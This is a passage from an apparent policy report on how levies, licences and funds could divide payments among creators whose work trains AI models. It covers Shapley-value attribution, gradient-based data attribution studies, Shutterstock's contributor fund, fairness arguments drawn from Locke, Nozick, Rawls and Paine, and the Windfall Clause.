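A levy or a blanket licence brings in one sum for many people, so the fund needs a rule for splitting it. Suppose a fund has $10,000 for two photographers whose pictures helped to train an image generator. Ana supplied 100 pictures and Ben 900. Equal shares give them $5,000 each. Payment by volume gives Ana $1,000 and Ben $9,000. If the fund pays by use, and Ana's pictures account for 60% of the pair's sales on a photo site, she gets $6,000 and Ben $4,000.

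### What each rule needs and how people cheat it

| Rule | What the fund needs | How recipients can cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | A list of who qualifies | Register twice under different names |
| Volume of work | A count of each owner's works | Upload masses of near-identical or AI-made works |
| Measured use | Records of sales, plays or lookups | Generate fake plays |
| Staff employed | Payroll records | Overstate hours, or count freelancers as employees |
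| Estimated contribution to the model | Access to the model and its training data, and a method of estimating influence | Submit copies, or lobby for the method that favours them |

If Ben registers a second time under another name, Ana's equal share falls to $3,333. If he uploads 1,000 more pictures of the same sunset, her share by volume falls from $1,000 to $500.

AI has made that kind of cheating very easy. The streaming service Deezer reported in April 2026 that AI had generated 44% of newly uploaded tracks, a figure cited in *What's a Credit Worth?* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). By October the share was above half on peak days. A fund may also pay for AI-generated work on purpose. Adobe pays a yearly bonus to contributors whose content it considered for training its Firefly image models, and the 2026 bonus counted AI-generated content alongside photographs. The bonus also depended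 on how many licences each contributor's content had sold, which limits the reward for uploading pictures that nobody wants.

Measured use is harder to fake because other people have to choose the work, but fraudsters can use software to imitate listeners. Deezer says up to 85% of streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Since training leaves no record of use, a fund for AI training would have to rely on sales or library loans, which show what readers like rather than which works helped the model.

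The Australian and Canadian news funds pay newsrooms according to how many editorial staff they have, and the Canadian auditor found some that had overstated their numbers. Staff numbers suit journalism because most journalists, unlike most novelists and photographers, have an employer.

### The Shapley value

Contribution is hard to define when sources overlap, although paying by it sounds like the most exact of these rules. The usual measure is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It is calculated by adding the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the total rises when each one joins. A source's share is its average increase over all the orders.

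Take three sources of training data. A and B are each worth 40 alone, and C is worth 10. Any two of them together are worth 50, and all three are worth 60.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 25 | 25 | 10 |

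The same calculation can be written as a formula. For *n* sources, the Shapley value of source *i* is the sum, over every set *S* that leaves *i* out, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where v is the value of a set and |S| is the number of sources in it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. For A, the sum is 40/3 + 10/6 + 40/6 + 10/3 = 25.

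*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists four properties that make the rule attractive, and no other rule has all four. The rule pays out the whole value, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to a source that adds nothing, and produces shares that add up correctly across several tasks.

*Compensation Design* (2026) describes an alternative from game theory, the "least core", which Harris, Prasad and Trockman propose for works that a model reads while it writes an answer. The least core compares what each source or group of sources receives with what it is worth on its own, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. In the example, it also gives 25, 25 and 10.

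### Why interchangeable works sell cheaply

A and B might be two news archives that cover mostly the same events. Each contains material worth 30 that the other also has, and material worth 10 that the other lacks. C is a small archive on a subject that neither A nor B covers.

If a developer negotiates with each archive separately, it will pay at most 10 for A, because without A it can still get 50 from B and C. It will also pay at most 10 each for B and C, so the three archives together can charge no more than 30 for data worth 60. A can charge no more than C can, even though A's data alone is worth four times as much as C's alone.

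The effect is stronger with more sources. If 100 websites carry the same material, worth 40 in total, the developer loses nothing if one site withdraws, so each site's price is zero. The Shapley value gives each site 0.4. Most writers are in roughly this position, since Jurcys and Fenwick put the value of adding any single work to a very large training set at close to zero.

If the three archives sell through one fund, a developer that refuses to pay loses 60 instead of 10. If every negotiation splits the gain equally, separate deals bring in 5 for each archive, or 15 in total, while the fund brings in 30. Dividing the 30 by Shapley value gives A and B 12.50 each and C 5. C gains nothing from joining because it already had no substitute. The developer pays the extra 15, which goes to A and B because they no longer compete with each other. With a levy, the law fixes the total, and the division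 rule decides only who gets it.

If a fund divided a fixed sum in proportion to what each source adds when it comes last, all three archives would get the same amount. Out of 60, C would get 20 instead of 10, and A and B would get less. The result is worse for two sources that are near-duplicates. Neither adds anything once the other is included, so both would get nothing.

The Shapley value avoids that mistake but rewards people who make copies. Suppose A's owner registers a second copy of its archive under another name. Three sources now split the 30 for the common material, so each gets 10. The two copies also split the 10 for A's own material, so each gets another 5. A's owner collects 30 instead of 25, and B falls from 25 to 20. With ten copies, A's owner would collect about 37 and B about 13.

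### Tracing an output to its sources

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, apply the Shapley value to individual AI outputs. They compare the probability that a model trained on a given set of sources would produce the same picture or text with the probability that a model trained only on public-domain material would. The set's value is the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, so each doubling of the first probability adds the same amount. To get each owner's share of the royalty on that output, they calculate the owners' Shapley values, replace negative values with zero, and divide each by the total.

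Each experiment involved a handful of owners. For art, the researchers trained an image model on the WikiArt collection without Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. The painter whose style an image resembled received the largest share. For text, they treated five collections as owners. When the output was a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts scored highest, followed closely by full medical papers. Wikipedia made a small contribution, and the proceedings of the European Parliament scored below zero.

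In a further test, Wang and colleagues treated Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google as the owners and asked the model for Coca-Cola and DHL logos. The four owners received nearly equal shares, which they regard as the right result because it favours nobody. But the shares always add up to 100%, so a fund that used them would split the income from a Coca-Cola logo among four companies that had contributed almost nothing to it. A fund would first have to check whether the owners together had made the output much more likely.

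The method can also set the developer's share. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the developer as one more contributor, without whom the data is worth nothing. In the three-archive example, the developer's Shapley value is 35 out of 60, which leaves 10 each for A and B and 5 for C.

They assume that owners are honest, and acknowledge that an owner could profit by submitting copies, splitting a collection or adding AI-generated images. They also expect the method to work best with few owners, because it requires a separately trained model for every combination of owners, so five owners require 32 models and twenty require more than a million. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* reduces the work by averaging over 64 random orders, but 1,000 sources could still require 64,000 models.

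Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) avoid the retraining in *Computational Copyright*. Their system for music, Generative Content ID, is named after the YouTube software that finds songs in uploaded videos and sends the advertising revenue to their owners. It also starts from the probability of an output, but estimates only how much that probability would fall if one piece were removed from the training set. This is the "comes last" measure, not the Shapley value, so it has the same problem with near-duplicates.

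It estimates that fall from gradients, which show how a small change in the model's parameters would affect its output. If a training piece and a generated piece push the parameters in similar directions, the training piece probably helped produce the generated one. To test the estimates, Deng and colleagues retrained their models without random groups of pieces and compared the real changes with the predicted ones. On a scale where 1 means the real and predicted changes ranked in the same order and 0 means no relation, their best method scored 0.35 for classical piano and 0.41 for pop songs.

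Software that measures how alike two pieces sound scored between 0.01 and 0.07 on the pop songs. Removing some pieces that sounded nothing like the output made the generated music noticeably less likely, and a fund that paid for resemblance would miss those pieces. Resemblance did pick out the few most influential pieces, however, and courts look for it when they decide whether a song infringes copyright.

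Even with the same scores, the payout formula makes a large difference. Deng and colleagues simulated royalties for 28,000 training pieces from 500 generated ones:

| Pieces paid for each output | Top 1% of pieces, equal payments | Top 1% of pieces, payments weighted by rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.6% of royalties | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 10.8% |

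Whoever chooses how many pieces to pay therefore has more influence over inequality than any improvement in the estimates is likely to have.

### Cheaper estimates that still disagree

In 2025, attribution for large models looked prohibitively expensive. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) describes valuing every item in a large training set as generally intractable, because measuring an item's value exactly requires training a new model without it. Balan, Gilbert and Collomosse (2025), in *Content ARCs*, concluded that causal attribution methods did not scale to billions of items.

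Estimates from gradients have since come to need much less computation. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the gradients of 3.8 million training examples into an index for a model with 70 billion parameters. Once the index was built, scoring 1,000 outputs against all the examples took about 14 minutes and 1.3 terabytes of storage. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for such calculations, is on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest earlier libraries.

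If storage and computing time grew in proportion to the number of works, three billion works would need about a petabyte of storage, and scoring 1,000 outputs would take about eight days on the same hardware. A billion-dollar fund could afford that, especially if it scored only a sample of outputs, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Building the index would cost more because it requires a pass through the entire training set. Li and colleagues worked only with the examples used to refine a finished model, and nobody has checked the method on a full pre-training set.

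Accuracy is the greater obstacle. In a small test, Li and colleagues removed 50 of 1,024 examples one at a time, retraining the model each time. The correlation between the estimated and real effects was about 0.40. Estimates this accurate are useful for finding examples worth inspecting, but payments based on them would send a lot of money to the wrong people.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether attribution is good enough to set royalties. They trained a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different artist each time. Two leading estimation methods ranked the artists about equally well, but their scores differed in size by a factor of about 1,000. A contract that paid a fixed amount per point might therefore pay the same artist $10 under one method and $10,000 under the other. This difference wouldn't affect how a fund divides a fixed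 sum, because multiplying every score by the same factor leaves each artist's share unchanged. But for 6 of the 22 artists under one method, and 3 under the other, the score tended to fall when the artist's true contribution rose, which would distort the shares.

Their payment rule combines a fixed fee with a royalty on the revenue that the scores attribute to the artist. The royalty rate is the reliability of the score, usually between 0 and 1, divided by the artist's risk aversion. For the median artist, the signal was about a twentieth as strong as the noise, which gives a reliability of about 0.05. With a risk aversion of 2, the royalty is about 2.4%, and nearly all the pay is a fixed fee. If signal and noise were equally strong, the royalty would be 25%. At most one of the 22 artists had scores precise enough for royalties to beat a fixed fee, and none of the 100 artists in a second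 experiment did.

The model also shows that a platform interested only in profit would pay a fixed fee even if attribution were perfect, because artists want extra pay for taking on the risk of royalties. Royalties make sense only if someone, such as a regulator, also wants payments to reflect contributions.

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-comparison models, and shared words. It tests how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher, where guessing is right half the time. Within a family, predictions were often right more than 75% of the time. Across families, only the methods based on shared words and on text comparison predicted each other with more than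 65% accuracy.

Schoenegger and Roth did not test which method is right, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters. But their results suggest that a fund's members would fight over the choice, because each publisher could find a respectable method that ranked its own articles highly. Schoenegger and Roth warn that people acting in bad faith could do this. A fund that pays by attribution should therefore commit to a method before anyone sees the scores. Zhang and colleagues add that creators should not report their own scores, because they could gain by smoothing them. They recommend that an outside auditor or a collecting society oversee the calculation.

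### Shutterstock's Contributor Fund

Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs and video, already has a fund that divides AI money among a very large number of people without trying to measure influence. It licenses collections of its content to AI developers, and contributors receive, on average, 20% of what the developers pay. Each person's share depends on how much of their content, including captions and keywords, went into the collections sold. The fund also includes income from AI-generated images that customers download from the site. According to TurboSquid's *What are Shutterstock datasets / data deals?*, payments go out every three to six months.

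Contributors have been able to opt out of future collections since January 2023, about a year and a half after Shutterstock began selling collections under terms of service that let it develop new products. Shutterstock keeps a database of the files in each collection, but contributors' earnings pages do not list them, so a photographer can't check the payment.

Shutterstock's payments to contributors are tiny. The photographer Robert Kneschke surveyed 58 contributors and found a median payment of $0.0069 per image, according to PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023). Multiplying that by the site's 615 million images gives about $4.24 million, assuming that the 58 were typical and that every image earned something. PhotographyTalk reports an average of $0.0078 per image, or about $78 for someone with 10,000 images. At that rate, a photographer would need about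 320,000 images to earn the $2,500 that HarperCollins offered the author of one book.

A more accurate division would not have helped most of them. If total payments were $4.24 million, even a perfect measure of influence could have moved only fractions of a cent from one picture to another. Payments were low because of the 20% rate, the prices developers paid and the number of pictures.

A drawback of payment by volume is that a photograph of a rare bird earns the same as another picture of a sunset. Since June 2023, Shutterstock has also accepted pictures for AI training that it would reject for its ordinary catalogue, so contributors can earn from pictures no human customer would want. Mass uploading has some limits, because Shutterstock's staff choose what goes into each collection and a picture earns nothing until they select it.

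### When precision is worth paying for

Precise attribution makes sense when there are few sources and each one makes a visible difference to the model. Suppose five archives share $50 million and each version of the model costs $100,000 to train. Training a version on each of the 32 possible combinations of archives would cost $3.2 million, about 6% of the fund, which is reasonable when the result could move several million dollars from one archive to another. With 20 archives, even the shortcut of adding them in 64 random orders could require 1,280 versions and cost $128 million, more than twice the fund.

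Dividing money by Shapley value also makes sense when an AI product looks up pages to answer a question. Five pages have only 32 possible combinations, and testing each one requires writing the answer again rather than training a model. In May 2026, Parallel (2026), a company that runs web searches for AI agents, launched a scheme called Index that pays website owners by estimated Shapley value. Its first partners include *The Atlantic*, PR Newswire and *Fortune*, according to Fortune (2026), which therefore has an interest in the scheme.

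Index pays more for content that is hard to replace, which gives publishers a good reason to do original reporting. It may also attract copyists. If ten sites rewrite an exclusive story, the story is no longer hard to replace, and those sites take part of the payment, as A's copies did in the example. Such a scheme therefore has to identify who published first.

A rough rule is better for dividing money among millions of small works. If each work earns 50 cents, the fund can't spend 10 cents measuring its contribution, and today's estimates would often be wrong. Counting works is good enough if the fund removes near-duplicates, caps each person's total and checks a random sample of claims. It is also useful to count sales or library loans, which cost more to fake than uploads.

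The fund's purpose also affects how to divide it. If the aim is to encourage new work, as Peukert argues, a fund could pay for recent work. In the model from *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, weighting payments by contribution can drive out creators whose data adds little.

A large fund could combine the two approaches. It could use attribution to divide the money between a few broad categories, such as news, books, music and photographs. Each of these is big enough to change the model, and attribution at this level would need only a handful of test models. Within each category, the fund could pay by title, sales or staff. An author could still lose money to another author's inflated claim, but not to large numbers of AI-generated songs.

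## Which arrangement is fair

People disagree over levies and bilateral licences partly because they disagree about what makes a payment fair. Four principles are common: people should receive the value they contributed, those who lose out should be compensated, payment should keep new work coming, and everyone has an equal claim to gains that rest on common knowledge. Writing each principle as a numbered argument makes it easier to find the step its opponents reject.

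### Receiving what you contributed

1. AI products earn money partly because developers trained them on other people's work.
2. Someone whose labour adds value to a product has a right to a share of that value.
3. Her share should equal the value that her labour added.
4. Developers therefore owe each author a payment in proportion to her contribution.

Authors as a group clearly add value to a model trained on millions of books, but the model would be almost the same without any one author's work.

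The idea that labour earns a share goes back to the English philosopher John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689). Locke held that God gave the earth to mankind in common, and that someone who gathers acorns makes them his own by mixing his labour with them, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others". The gatherer does not need everyone's consent, Locke says, because people would have starved if they had needed it.

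Both sides of the AI dispute can use Locke's argument. A developer can say that it gathered text from the open web and left all of it in place, like Locke's man who drinks from a river and leaves a whole river for the next. An author can answer that a novel, unlike a river, is the product of someone's labour. Locke also says that a person should not meddle with what someone else's labour has improved, because doing so shows a desire for "the benefit of another's Pains". The author has the better reading of Locke, although the developer has deprived her of a possible payment and not of the novel itself.

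*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) asks whether the labour in a generated picture is the user's, the engineers' or that of the countless people whose pictures trained the model. Locke similarly listed the people whose labour goes into a loaf of bread, including those who broke the oxen and dug the iron for the plough. Those people presumably sold their work to the next person in the chain, but a novelist whose book is in a training set sold nothing to the developer, so her claim is still unsettled.

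The American libertarian Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, doubted that mixing labour with something makes it yours. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea, with radioactive molecules so that it can be traced, comes to own the sea or has wasted the juice. Similarly, attribution software might trace a novelist's work into a model without showing that she owns any of the model. Nozick also considered limiting a worker's claim to the value she added, but wrote that nobody had devised a workable scheme for this.

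Matching the share to the value added runs into another difficulty. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls treated society as a cooperative venture whose members need principles for dividing its benefits. He rejected contribution as a basic principle because the value of a person's work depends on what buyers want and how many others offer the same skill. If a country educates more people, he noted, educated workers earn a smaller premium, though they work just as well. In the earlier example of three archives, a news archive was worth 40 alone, 25 by Shapley value and 10 as the last to join. Each figure measures its contribution correctly, so choosing between them takes some other idea of fairness. The argument from contribution shows that a developer owes the novelist something, but not how much.

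### Compensating those who lose

1. Generative AI costs some people part of their income.
2. Whoever profits from something that costs others their income must make good the loss.
3. AI companies therefore owe those people compensation, whether or not they used their work.

The evidence from freelance platforms supports the claim about lost income. The dispute is over whether people who lose income to competition are owed compensation. Nozick accepted that anyone who takes something out of common use must compensate those left worse off. But he expressly excluded the case where someone acquires materials, makes what another person sells and competes with her. In his example, a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and sells it only on his own terms wrongs nobody, because others could have bought the same chemicals. On this view, a translator has no more of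 a claim against an AI company than against a cheaper human translator.

One reply is that AI differs from an ordinary competitor because the profession supplied the material used to replace it. Pasquale and colleagues expect AI to displace millions of workers whose works trained it. This is a good reply for translators whose translations are in the training data, but not for those whose work no developer copied.

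Thomas Paine's *Agrarian Justice*, written in the winter of 1795–96, offers a way to help the translator without blaming anyone. Paine thought that private ownership of land had left millions of Europeans worse off than if they had been born before civilisation began. He did not blame the landowners, because "the fault is in the system", and proposed compensating people from a charge on inheritances. Rawls likewise thought that public transfers, rather than wages, should take account of people's needs. If society owes the translator support on these grounds, it owes the same to a call-centre worker whom software replaces, and the money should come from taxpayers generally. That is a stronger basis for her claim than a rule that competitors must pay for the customers they win.

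### Keeping new work coming

1. AI products and their users need a steady supply of new human work.
2. People will make too little of it unless someone pays them.
3. Payments from AI companies will reach the people who could make it.
4. AI companies should therefore pay for new work.

This argument gives nobody a right to payment. A retired novelist gets nothing, however much her books helped, and the case for paying would disappear if AI no longer needed new human work.

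News publishers plainly need to be paid. Fagan (2026) observes that AI summaries are keeping readers away from publishers' websites just as AI has come to depend more on such material. Thomas Malone, one of the scholars behind the "learnright", told MIT Sloan that incentives to create would probably fall greatly without something like it. But people create for different reasons. A newspaper cannot send a reporter to a trial without paying her. Academics still publish, though *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* points out that they seldom earn anything directly from their papers, and people answer questions on forums for free.

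Whether the money reaches people who will make something new depends on how the payment is designed. A lump sum for an old archive goes to its owner, who may spend it on anything, while a payment per working journalist comes much closer to funding new work. Payments can also change what creators do. In the marketplace model in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, payment for training data left the weaker creator with no customers and no other income.

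*Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) describes two camps. One wants free use to promote technological progress, and the other wants strong property rights to support human creativity. Both argue from consequences, so better evidence could narrow the gap between them, but it cannot settle whether people's labour entitles them to a share of the value AI creates.

### An equal claim to common knowledge

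1. AI rests on knowledge that mankind holds in common.
2. Whoever profits from common property owes its other owners a return.
3. The owners have equal shares.
4. Everyone therefore has an equal claim to part of the gains from AI.

Paine made this argument about land. Because nobody made the earth, a farmer owns the value that cultivation adds but not the soil, and owes the community what Paine called a ground-rent. The rent would go into a national fund that paid everyone £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. Rich and poor would both receive the payments, since they were "a right, and not a charity". Paine put the community's share at a tenth of all property, which matches his estimate that cultivation had made land ten times as valuable.

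Knowledge differs from land in that people made it. Paine himself separated natural property, such as earth, air and water, from property that people invent, and thought equal shares of invented property impossible because people do not contribute equally. Nozick adds that believers in collective property have to explain how the group came to own it. One answer is that most of the people who built up human knowledge are dead, and the law already passes their work to the public. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) makes this point about patents and copyrights, which expire, but the argument does not cover a novel still in copyright.

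The analogy also fails because ground-rent compensates people for being kept off the land a farmer has fenced, whereas a developer that trains a model on Newton's physics leaves that physics available to everyone.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, rely on reciprocity instead of ownership. They argue that people who draw on a shared effort to build knowledge should give something back to it. They consider Nozick's objection that nobody has to pay for a public good that simply comes their way. Their reply is that AI developers do not receive knowledge passively, because they use it on an industrial scale to make commercial products. This is a good answer, but it doesn't settle how much developers should give back.

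Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also ask whether fishers, young children and people on remote islands contributed to AI. They reply that nobody can separate contributions that finely, so the best practical course is to make sure everyone benefits. The weakest step in their argument is that they leave open whether the shares should be equal. Developers can also argue that they already give a lot back through taxes, wages and free products.

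### Five hard cases

The table shows four arrangements applied to five people. The levy fund charges for training and pays authors and publishers. The collective licence is voluntary, and the bargaining law resembles the Australian and Canadian news laws.

| | Levy fund | Collective licence | Bargaining law | Bilateral deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translator who loses work, with none of it in the training data | Nothing, unless the rules include displaced workers | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
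| Novelist whose book developers used, with no loss of sales | A payment at the fund's rate | A share, if her society sells a training licence | Nothing, because the law covers only news | A fee if a developer wants the book, often shared with her publisher |
| Unpaid forum contributor | A few cents at most | Nothing, because no society represents her | Nothing | Nothing, because the forum's owner keeps the fee |
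| Small-language newspaper | Depends on how the fund divides its money | A small share | A right to bargain if a platform falls under the law | An offer only if a developer needs the language |
| Author who refuses on principle | Money, but no way to refuse the use | Can stay out, or opt out if the law extends the licence | Can decline to bargain, but gains no veto | Can refuse, where training needs permission |

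The translator gets nothing in most cells because these arrangements pay for the use of works, and losing customers does not give her a work to license. A levy on AI services could fund payments to her whether or not her work was in the training data. The fund would have to decide who counts as displaced by AI, which is hard because a translator may also lose clients when a publisher puts out fewer books.

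The principles differ most in the novelist's case. The developer owes her money if payment should reflect contribution, but not if it should compensate for harm in the ordinary sense. The French rule for private copying, however, would count the licence fee she never received as harm. A fund meant to keep new work coming should pay her only if she is likely to write another book.

Reddit pays its users nothing from its licences. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) predicts that vast numbers of people who built resources such as Wikipedia will find such outcomes unjust, since AI companies hope for trillions and the payments so far are in the low billions. Although the forum contributor posted for free and accepted the forum's terms, she was writing for other readers, perhaps ten years before anyone trained a chatbot on her answers, so her consent to this use is weak. She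 is one of millions, and sending each of them 50 cents would cost more than the payment is worth. Funding the shared resources she helped to build, as Creative Commons proposes, fits her case better.

Suppose the newspaper has 20,000 readers and no other good source of text exists in its language. If better performance in the language is worth $5 per reader to a developer, the archive is worth $100,000. The newspaper could ask for a large part of that sum, but negotiating costs of $200,000, the figure used earlier, would prevent the deal. A fund that pays by readership would give the newspaper very little, but one that pays by staff, with extra weight for small or minority outlets, could pay for a reporter.

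The details of a bargaining law matter as much. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a tax credit based on how much a company pays creators encourages a few large deals, while one based on how many creators it pays encourages many small ones. Australia bases its credit mostly on the amount paid but requires deals with at least eight news groups, and the newspaper may not be among them.

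Paine would have let anyone who did not want their payment leave it in the common fund. That suits someone who does not need the money, but not an author who objects to AI developers using their work. According to *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), by researchers at Sony AI, creators see consent and control as preconditions for compensation, and many doubt that developers will respect their choices. Even bilateral licensing protects such an author only where the law requires developers to get permission.

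### Who sets the terms

An unfair process can produce a fair payment. An arrangement is easier to accept if the people it affects have a say in the terms, can read them and can appeal.

Bilateral deals do worst on openness. Two companies set the terms and usually keep them secret. Either can sue if the other breaks the contract, but a freelancer whose articles are in the archive has no part in the negotiations and often cannot find out the price. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) found that every creative worker in its sample wanted payment for training use, and suggested that professional associations or unions set minimum terms, which would give freelancers a say before a publisher signs.

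The rules of bargaining laws are public, but most of the money moves through private contracts. An Australian publisher that no platform chooses to deal with has nobody to appeal to. Canada's fund has a public formula for dividing the money, but Google and the government negotiated the total.

Collective licences often have published tariffs, and in some countries a court or tribunal can review them. Members can vote, but the largest may dominate, as publishers do on the board of the American streaming collective. The French levy is the most open of the examples. Its commission publishes its minutes and rates, and payers can challenge it in court. However, recipients hold half of the commission's seats, and phone buyers have only consumer groups to represent them.

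In all of these arrangements, it helps an author to know whether a developer used her work. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* points out that rights holders cannot inspect a training set. Their only routine source of information is the summary that EU law requires developers to publish, which was designed more for regulators than for authors. Wolters Kluwer reports that in March 2026 the European Parliament asked for full transparency and for a presumption of infringement against developers that fail to provide it. Developers could rebut the presumption with their own records, so the burden of proof would fall on the side that has the evidence. A levy on revenue depends less on such rules, because an author does not have to prove copying before the developer pays.

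Rawls proposed that people choose the principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Someone who did not know whether she would be a best-selling novelist or a forum contributor would probably want public terms and a right of appeal. But Rawls warned that his principles might not suit private agreements, so this test applies to a country's whole system of payment more than to any one contract.

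### The case for deals

The best argument for deals is that they require consent beforehand. One of Nozick's reasons for not letting people do as they like to others and pay compensation afterwards was that if the payment only covers the victim's loss, the person who caused it keeps the whole gain. He therefore wanted the people involved to negotiate the amount whenever they can. In the earlier bargaining example, a payment equal to the publisher's loss would be $3 million, while the negotiated price was $5.5 million.

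Negotiated prices can also reflect differences that a formula would miss, such as how hard an archive is to replace. Licensing is feasible at a useful scale, at least for pictures and video. *Dream machine* (2026) cites Getty's image generator and Moonvalley's video model, both trained on licensed material, as evidence against the claim that AI cannot be built with consent.

A strong objection to bilateral licences is that they leave people out. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* says that nobody can poll everyone who wrote the internet, and *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) says that one-by-one negotiation excludes many independent creators. The price of a licence also depends on things other than the quality of the work, such as the developer's legal risk.

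A defender of bilateral licences can reply that nobody is entitled to a buyer. A novelist whom no publisher wants has suffered no injustice, and neither has a blogger whom no AI company approaches. This holds if the company doesn't use her blog. But where the law lets developers train without a licence, the company can use her work without making her an offer. The moral case for bilateral licences is therefore much weaker in those countries.

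### The case for funds

A fund can cover people whom no company would approach, on terms that are the same for everyone. A novelist does not need a lawyer or a famous name to be paid, and a start-up pays the same rate as Google. The law can also charge for the use of works whose owners nobody can find. These are strong attractions for someone who does not know which side of the market she will end up on.

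The author who refuses to license her work is the hardest case for this argument. The fund takes away her veto and pays her for a use she thinks is wrong. The payment may look to her like an attempt to buy her approval. Supporters of the fund can answer that her veto was often worthless already, because she could not detect the copying or afford to sue. But that is as much a reason to improve enforcement as to abolish the veto.

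A better reply is to combine a levy with a right to opt out. Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun proposed this in 2024, and the German government's recent plan for AI output has a similar structure. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag argues that such schemes cannot work at the scale of the internet. An opt-out has to cover every copy of a work, including those other people have posted elsewhere. An opt-out could work reasonably well for a published novel, because the title and author identify most copies, but Sag is probably right about forum posts and photographs.

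Funds also treat works alike even when they contribute unequally, which people who think payment should match contribution will dislike. But when payments are small, even an underpaid author may prefer a rough rule to expensive measurement of each work's contribution.

### Which principle each arrangement serves

Bilateral deals reward contribution, but only as measured by what a work is worth to one buyer. They respect a refusal to license where the law supports it. They also encourage new work when a company pays for continuing access, but much less when it buys an old archive.

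A collective licence also pays people for their contribution, usually estimated from how much their work is used. The payments are less precise but reach more people, and people can still choose whether to join. The news laws are mainly meant to support new work, and their funds pay for journalists' jobs.

A levy can serve different principles depending on its rules. If companies owe it for training and the fund pays out according to use, it roughly serves the principle of contribution. If they owe it for selling AI services and the money supports people who have lost work, it serves compensation. If the fund pays for new books or reporting, it serves incentives. The same 5% charge could do any of these, so people who support "a levy" may want quite different things.

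These aims can coexist. A country could require permission from large archives, run a fund for smaller works and support displaced translators from general taxation. But the aims compete when they draw on the same money. If a country of 50 million people divided a $100 million fund equally, each person would get $2. If it divided the fund among 10,000 working writers instead, each would get $10,000, which could pay for several months of work. At that size, reserving the money for writers is easier to defend than sharing it equally, even for someone who accepts that everybody has a claim.

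## From creators' payments to sharing an AI windfall

A fund of $100 million is too small to share among a whole country, but some people expect AI to produce gains thousands of times larger. They have proposed three main ways to share these gains. AI companies could promise to give away extreme profits, the public could own part of the companies, or governments could tax what the companies sell and the computers they run. All of these plans could pay people whose work no developer used.

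### The Windfall Clause

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI company signs a contract now to donate part of any extreme profits later. O'Keefe and colleagues tie the donation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the slice of profit inside its bracket:

| Slice of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share donated |
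| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It keeps all of the first $268 billion. It donates 1% of the next $2,412 billion, or $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion, or $464 billion. The donations total $488 billion, just under 10% of its profit.

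The promise costs a company little while nobody knows which company will make windfall profits. For a company that in 2019 had a 1% chance of making them, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost of all its future donations at $649 million, discounted at 10% a year. (Discounting from 2060 back to 2019 at that rate gives nearer $1 billion.) By comparison, Gilead Sciences, a drug company and the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year alone.

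The low cost also makes the clause easier to defend in American courts, which judge a company's gifts by what the directors could expect when they decided. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were worth little at the time and later brought him more than $5 billion. By the same reasoning, a company that signs when it already looks likely to win would be giving up far more, so its directors would have more to explain to shareholders.

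The brackets have a weakness that the example doesn't show, which is that they raise much less money when the same earnings are split among several companies. If gross world product is $100 trillion, one company earning $1.8 trillion owes $169 billion, while two companies earning $900 billion each owe $8 billion apiece, or $16 billion together. A company therefore has a strong reason to split itself in two, and the fund would receive very little from a windfall that competition spread over many companies.

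O'Keefe and colleagues worry about contractual loopholes and strategic accounting, and they accept that taxation might be better overall. But they argue that the clause needs only a company's signature, not a political majority, and that the money can go to people in any country.

### Public ownership

A public wealth fund holds investments on behalf of citizens and pays out part of the return. OpenAI has proposed one that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. The company left open how to finance the fund, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested a 2.5% tax on companies above a certain valuation. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) presents such ideas as a starting point for discussion.

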